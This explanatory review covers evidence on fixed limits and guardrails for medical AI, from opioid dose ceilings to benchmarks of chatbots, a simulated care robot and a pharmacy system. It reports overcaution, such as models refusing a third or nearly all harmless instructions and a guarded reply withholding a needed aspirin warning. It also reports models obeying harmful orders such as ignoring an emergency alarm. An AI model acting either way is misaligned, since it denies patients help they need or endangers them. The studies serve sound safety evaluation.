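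Among 1.4 million American veterans, Oliva, Bowe and colleagues (2020) found that those who stopped opioids were more likely to die of an overdose or suicide than those who continued. The difference grew with the length of treatment, from about 1.7 times the risk for people who had taken opioids for a month or less to nearly seven times the risk for those who had taken them for more than 400 days.

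These associations have an obvious alternative explanation. Doctors often reduce a dose because something has already gone wrong, such as a patient running out of tablets early or becoming suicidal. Such patients would have a higher risk of overdose even if the dose had stayed the same. The studies adjusted for recorded illnesses and other drugs, but insurance claims rarely include a doctor's suspicions.

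Two later studies tried to deal with this problem. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) compared the same patients before their dose reduction and one to two years after it began. This removes the effect of differences between people that do not change over time, such as a long history of depression. Overdoses or withdrawal were still about one and a half times as frequent after the reduction, and so were mental health crises. These increases could still have occurred because some patients' lives were already getting worse for other reasons.

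Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022) used the records of about 200,000 patients on stable long-term doses, with no signs of misuse, to imitate a randomised trial. They estimated that about 1.1% would have an overdose or a suicidal event within 11 months if their doctors tapered the dose, compared with 1.0% if the dose stayed the same. The difference is much smaller than in the earlier studies, which suggests that some of the danger those studies found came from doctors' reasons for reducing the dose. But a policy meant to prevent overdoses should lower this risk, and the estimate was slightly higher with tapering.

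None of these studies could distinguish patients who had agreed to a lower dose from those who had it forced on them by a rule, so they measure the risk of reducing doses in general, not the effect of a limit. A forced reduction could well be more dangerous, because the patient is less prepared for it and the doctor may be working to a deadline. In April 2019 the FDA warned of severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide in patients whose opioids had been stopped suddenly or reduced too fast. It based the warning on individual case reports, which can show that such harm happens but not how often.

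The evidence for the ceilings and the evidence against them thus have the same weakness. Patients on high and low doses differ in ways other than dose, and so do patients whose doses are and are not reduced. If the studies of dose reduction are dismissed because they show only association, the same objection applies to the original thresholds. Both sets of findings can also be true, because raising a dose may be dangerous for a new patient, while lowering it may be dangerous for someone whose body has adapted to it over ten years.

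### The 2022 revision

In April 2019 Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who wrote the guideline, objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that some policies went beyond its recommendations. They criticised hard dose limits and abrupt reductions in particular.

The CDC's new guideline, published in November 2022, removed the numbers from the recommendation on dose. It still advises doctors to start with the lowest effective dose and to avoid raising it to levels where the extra benefit is likely to be small compared with the extra risk. The supporting text still mentions that many patients gain little from doses above 50 MME. A separate recommendation advises doctors not to stop opioids abruptly or cut high doses quickly unless there is a threat to life, such as signs of an impending overdose. The guideline also states that nobody should apply it as an inflexible standard of care or turn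 it into law.

The CDC gave two main reasons for the change: new evidence on the dangers of reducing doses, and misapplication of the old thresholds in ways that contributed to untreated pain, withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behaviour. The agency had learned that other bodies would use its published numbers without the accompanying guidance. It had not concluded that high doses were safe.

The revision also exposed a technical weakness in fixed ceilings, which depend on the factors used to convert doses. Each milligram of the opioid hydromorphone equaled 4 MME in the 2016 guideline and equals 5 in the 2022 guideline, so a patient taking 20 mg a day went from 80 MME to 100 on the same dose. Software with a ceiling of 90 MME would have allowed the prescription under the old conversion and blocked it under the new one.

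No Utah pilot lets an AI prescribe opioids, but the same problem can arise with any drug that is dangerous both to start at a high dose and to stop quickly, such as the sedative alprazolam. If an AI may never recommend more than a set daily dose, then for a patient who has taken more than that for years, it can only recommend a cut, possibly a sudden one, or nothing. A safer rule would also limit changes to the dose. The AI could not recommend raising anyone's dose above the limit or reducing it rapidly. Patients already above the limit would be referred to a clinician and given enough of the drug to last until the appointment.

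## Evidence from tests of language models

An absolute limit on what an AI may recommend is useful only if the AI would otherwise recommend something harmful. Studies of hard stops and opioid limits involve human prescribers, so they cannot show how often an AI would do this. Researchers have therefore tested the models themselves, mostly on written cases.

### How much harm a ban could prevent

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; latest version July 2026) measured how often AI advice could cause severe harm. Its 100 cases are based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Each case has ten variants that change the description but not the right advice.

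For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. A 1 meant that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 meant that not taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

The team tested 20 language models and four medical AI tools that look up articles and guidelines before answering. Each system made a potentially severe error in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, and the medical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test.

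A rule that only forbids outputs cannot prevent an omission. Suppose each faulty case contained one severe error and a fifth of those errors were harmful recommendations rather than omissions. Even a perfect set of bans would then prevent a severe error in only about 5% of cases with the worst system and 0.6% with the best. Omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models, so the 5% is probably too high and the 0.6% too low.

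A rule can block a bad recommendation without providing a good one. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy, and wanted to continue treatment with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a cautious second attempt as reasonable. A rule against repeating a drug after a severe infusion reaction would have blocked that advice. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose, but it also recommended involving the oncologist, referring the patient urgently to an allergy specialist and explaining which symptoms need emergency care.

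Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary system that never recommends anything. It would break no prohibition, but it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. A doctor who got no answer from an AI would rarely do nothing, so the comparison overstates the harm from blocking an AI's recommendations. The comparison is more realistic for a patient who has no doctor.

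Rules that require certain content would help mainly with omissions that recur from case to case. Many omissions in the study concerned counselling and follow-up, and a rule could require every answer to list the symptoms for which a patient should go to hospital. It is much harder to write a rule that requires the one blood test a particular patient needs. When the team tried the looser measure of instructing the models to be complete, the general-purpose models improved but the medical tools got worse. A reviewer can add a missing test, which a ban cannot do, and having another model review the answer also helped if the final reviewer was a strong model.

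These percentages are not rates of injury. The grading software often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. A more lenient grader would probably still find more omissions than commissions, but perhaps not four times as many. The cases were difficult and came from outpatient clinics, so the results may not apply to simple questions or hospital emergencies.

### What physicians did with the advice

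A hospital might expect doctors to fill any gaps in the AI advice they read. In a randomised study for the same project, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They used ordinary references for two, had access to GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two.

The physicians wrote higher-scoring plans when they were allowed to use AI. Yet they often left out good recommendations the AI had given them, and even with its help they scored below leading models working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either set alone, because the physicians and the model made different mistakes.

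Physicians who overlook good advice on the screen are unlikely to think of all the good advice that a rule has removed. The physicians in the study also contributed actions that the AI had missed, which supports keeping them involved. The study graded written plans and did not follow any patients.

### When obeying the rule counts as safety

Tests of added guardrails often report large improvements, but their size depends heavily on what the researchers count as unsafe. In *CareGuardAI*, a small model sorts each patient's question by risk and looks for facts such as pregnancy. Fixed rules then turn the result into instructions, such as not to prescribe, for the main model, GPT-4o-mini. On 466 questions designed to provoke unsafe replies, this stage alone reduced the rate of safety violations from 19.7% to 2.8%.

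| Type of question | Violations without the guardrail | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a prescription | 57.7% | 11.3% |
| Invites an overconfident diagnosis | 30.3% | 0.0% |
| Invites harmful advice | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Invites health misinformation | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Invites bias or stigma | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages correspond to about 92 violations without the guardrail and 13 with it. Questions about prescriptions and diagnoses account for 75 of the 79 violations in that difference. The study counts diagnosing and prescribing without proper context as violations, and the guardrail's instructions discourage both. Part of the improvement therefore reflects the model following its instructions, whether or not the original replies would have hurt anyone.

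In one of the paper's examples, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. Without the guardrail, GPT-4o-mini tells her to consult her healthcare provider, explains that doctors sometimes recommend low doses for women at risk of preeclampsia, and warns that regular or high doses are usually inadvisable in pregnancy. The paper classifies this reply as a high-risk prescription. With the guardrail, the model tells her that aspirin has some uses and some risks and that she should ask her obstetrician or midwife. The second reply follows the rule more closely, but it leaves out the warning about regular doses, which she might need before her next appointment.

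Some of the other replies the guardrail prevented were probably dangerous, but the violation rate does not distinguish them from the aspirin reply. Google's patient-interviewing system gave no individualized advice in 90% of consultations, a figure that likewise measures how often it followed its rule.

The full version of *CareGuardAI* adds two evaluators, which score each reply for clinical risk and invented facts. It releases a reply only if both scores are low. On the same questions, 98.7% of replies met this standard, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4o-mini alone. But these percentages rely on the same evaluators that decide which replies to release, so a dangerous reply they fail to detect would count as meeting the standard.

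AI judges can also give the same answers different harm ratings. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five models rate 2,849 medical answers, and one model's social harm scores averaged about twice the panel's mean. A study that relied on that model alone would have reported much more social harm.

### Measuring over-refusal

A fair test of a guardrail must also measure over-refusal, and the results depend on what counts as a refusal. *HealMed* (2026) counted only replies that explicitly declined a medical question and gave no useful information. By that measure, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of 3,600 questions and GPT-4o refused 0.44%, although its rate reached 2% in Zulu. Lyu and colleagues' revised guardrail blocked 16% of replies to prompts that sounded risky but were mostly harmless. Neither count would include the guarded reply about aspirin, which withheld useful information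 without refusing.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models as the controller of a robot in a simulated patient room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm, and a harmless rewrite of each one. On average, the models violated medical ethics in response to 54.4% of the harmful instructions and refused 11.9% of the harmless ones.

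Across the 72 models, the two rates had almost no rank correlation (ρ = −0.099). A value of −1 would mean that safer models always refused more harmless requests. The result shows that a model can be safe without refusing everything, but it doesn't show that a developer can make a model more cautious without drawbacks.

The trade-off was strong within a single company's models, with a correlation of −0.893 among seven Claude models and −0.821 among seven Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions. One likely explanation is that some models understand requests much better than others, which improves both rates and hides the trade-off when researchers compare all 72 models. The results within each family are therefore more relevant to a developer deciding how cautious to make one model. However, seven models is a small sample, and successive versions differ in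 more than their caution.

Nakao and Takemoto then added a reminder to the prompts of the 17 least safe models, telling them to behave responsibly. The models' average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

None of these tests involved an absolute limit, such as removing the robot's command for changing a life-support machine's settings, because the models could still follow a harmful instruction.

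A model can fail to object to a dangerous treatment when it appears in a clinical trial report. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in reports of real trials with other things, including heroin and mustard gas. They asked nine models what the evidence showed, and none refused on safety grounds. The models were summarising trials rather than advising a patient, so the test may overstate the danger. Still, an allow-list of drugs would keep mustard gas out of a recommendation, however convincing the evidence looked.

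### Treatments that need a second look

Many treatments are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong for a patient, and an AI can err by treating them as either. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 fictional lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment for an AI to check. In 60 of them, the drug suited the tumour but an oncologist needed to review the plan, for example because the patient was very frail.

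Ashrafi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, each with four kinds of prompt. The eight combinations mislabelled between 83.3% and 100% of the 60 cases that needed review. The combination that was most accurate overall got all 60 wrong, clearing 31 without asking for a review and rejecting 29 as unsupported. Ashrafi and colleagues call both mistakes over-refusal, although clearing a treatment that needs review is closer to the opposite. The same combination scored 90.1 out of 100 for safety, because the score gave most weight to other errors, such as approving a drug that did not suit the tumour.

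The researchers also built a checker that uses only fixed rules. It checks separately whether the evidence supports the drug, whether important facts are missing and whether the patient needs a review. It mislabelled four of the 60 cases and approved no unsupported treatment. This result supports referral as an alternative to allowing or blocking a treatment. The result is weaker evidence that fixed rules are more accurate, because the researchers built the checker and the test from the same evidence and definitions.

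When the team removed five of the 15 tumour profiles from the database, the checker's accuracy on the 165 affected cases fell to 47.9%. It caught every unsafe recommendation but now classified many well-supported treatments as lacking information. A hospital that fails to update an allow-list could see a similar result.

Two oncologists reviewed 50 of the cases. One agreed with every label and the other with 34. The benchmark labeled ten of the 50 as lacking essential information, but the second oncologist agreed with only one of those labels, often judging that the record already held enough evidence. Specialists can therefore disagree about whether a missing fact should stop a recommendation, even when the rule's author considers the matter settled.

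### Emergencies in consumer chatbots

Telling a patient to go to hospital is a natural thing for a rule to require of clinical AI. In a KFF survey cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of people who got health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. If the chatbot misses an emergency at that stage, nobody else may notice it in time.

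OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the service on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

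All 64 responses concerned either worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a further test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reactions, ChatGPT Health made the right recommendation every time. But it advised a doctor's appointment in 65% of responses to cases that people could have managed at home.

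In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health reported that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of inadequate breathing, but discounted this because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The patient had already used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. A rule that sends every such patient to the emergency department, regardless of how well they can speak, would have prevented the error. Such a rule would also send some people to hospital unnecessarily, and the study did not test one.

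Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, question how much can be concluded from the 52% figure. The original test made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. With the same prompt and the basic versions of the four emergency descriptions, six other models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses. When the models answered a more natural message in their own words, the figure rose to 50%. But all the replies in that 50% recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as equivalent to waiting 24 to 48 hours.

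The replication did not include ChatGPT Health, which may perform worse than the other models. It shows that the failure rate depends on how researchers score ordinary advice. A rule requiring an exact instruction, such as "go to the emergency department now", would make compliance easier to check and the advice harder for a patient to misread.

Newer general-purpose chatbots also miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk respiratory cases. Each chatbot answered only 50 such cases, so these rates are imprecise.

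### Crisis messages that did not appear

ChatGPT Health had a form of required content, a banner linking to the 988 crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions. The banner appeared for four of the descriptions but not for any version of the other ten.

In one case, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal laboratory results, which do not make an overdose less likely. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

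The crisis number is the same for everyone, so these failures came from the mechanism that triggers the banner. Developers therefore need to test that mechanism on many descriptions of the same danger, including some with irrelevant reassuring details. The study tested the service at only one point in time, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

Giving a crisis line number is also only part of a good response. *Large language models for late-life depression* judged the crisis response complete in 12 of 30 cases for ChatGPT, eight for Gemini and four for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. A rule requiring a crisis number would correct some incomplete replies but would not make a chatbot ask whether the person has the means to act.

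### Amazon Pharmacy's stop rules

Field data on fixed rules are scarce. The best available come from Amazon Pharmacy, where Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, tested a system called MEDIC on live prescriptions. MEDIC turns a prescriber's shorthand into directions that a patient can follow. A small language model identifies the parts, such as dose and frequency, and fixed logic assembles them into a sentence. MEDIC stops without making a suggestion if it finds any of five problems:

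- The directions conflict with the pharmacy's drug database.
- A part of the directions has more than one value.
- There is a dose but no verb, such as "take".
- The frequency is missing.
- The drug is a tablet or capsule and the dose is missing.

When MEDIC stops, a pharmacy technician can still write the directions, and a pharmacist checks them whether or not the AI helped. The patient still gets the medicine, so stopping does much less harm here than in a chatbot with no staff to take over.

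Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a model trained on 1.5 million past prescriptions without stop rules. On 1,200 prescriptions, the unguarded model made about 151 potential errors for every 100 that MEDIC made. About 58 of the 151 were on prescriptions where MEDIC also made a suggestion, and the other 93 were on the roughly one-fifth that MEDIC declined. The unguarded model was more accurate where both gave an answer. MEDIC did better overall only because it declined the difficult cases, which the unguarded model answered confidently.

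The comparison favours MEDIC somewhat. It counts no errors in the prescriptions that MEDIC declined, but technicians who write directions themselves also make mistakes.

The stop rules mainly catch incomplete or contradictory directions. The paper's example of a dangerous error is a weekly dose of methotrexate entered as "take 20 mg by mouth once daily". That direction has a verb, one dose and one frequency, so the rules could stop it only if it conflicted with the drug database. A separate check in MEDIC compares the technician's entry with the prescriber's original and should reveal the change from weekly to daily, but it could not reveal a mistake by the prescriber.

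During the live test, near misses fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). A near miss is an error that somebody catches and corrects before the medicine reaches the patient. This is better evidence than a score on imaginary cases, but it does not isolate the effect of the stop rules from the rest of the system. The number would also fall if pharmacists became less watchful and caught fewer errors. Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024), in *Using AI to improve medication safety*, argue that reducing medication errors for patients will require more than translating prescriptions into plain English.

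### The same AI with and without a limit

The fairest way to test a limit would be to give some patients an AI with the limit and others the same AI without it, then compare the two groups' health. No published trial appears to have done this.

The closest comparison uses written plans instead of patients. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) describes an AI that writes exercise plans, with a fixed rule check that finds and corrects violations of safety constraints. For 300 profiles of people with cancer, 99.0% of the plans had no detected violation. This fell to 62.0% without the rule check and to 76.3% without a second safety review that used a language model.

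Fixed rules clearly reduced this AI's violations, but a reduction is almost inevitable when a check corrects them. The comparison does not show how many people the uncorrected plans would have injured. The check also repairs a plan instead of withholding it, so the result provides little evidence about limits that leave the patient with no recommendation.

Some developers are open about this gap. *ClinGuard* (2026) presents software that checks an AI's proposed actions against a hospital's policies and records why it allowed or blocked each one. The paper does not claim that the software improves safety or reduces work, because the team has tried it only on past records.

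A trial that measured injuries would have to be large. If an unrestricted AI seriously injured two patients in every 1,000 and a limit halved that number, researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular chatbot has enough users, but its developer seldom learns what happens to them after the conversation ends. A pharmacy or health system can follow its patients more easily, though it may need years to enrol enough of them.
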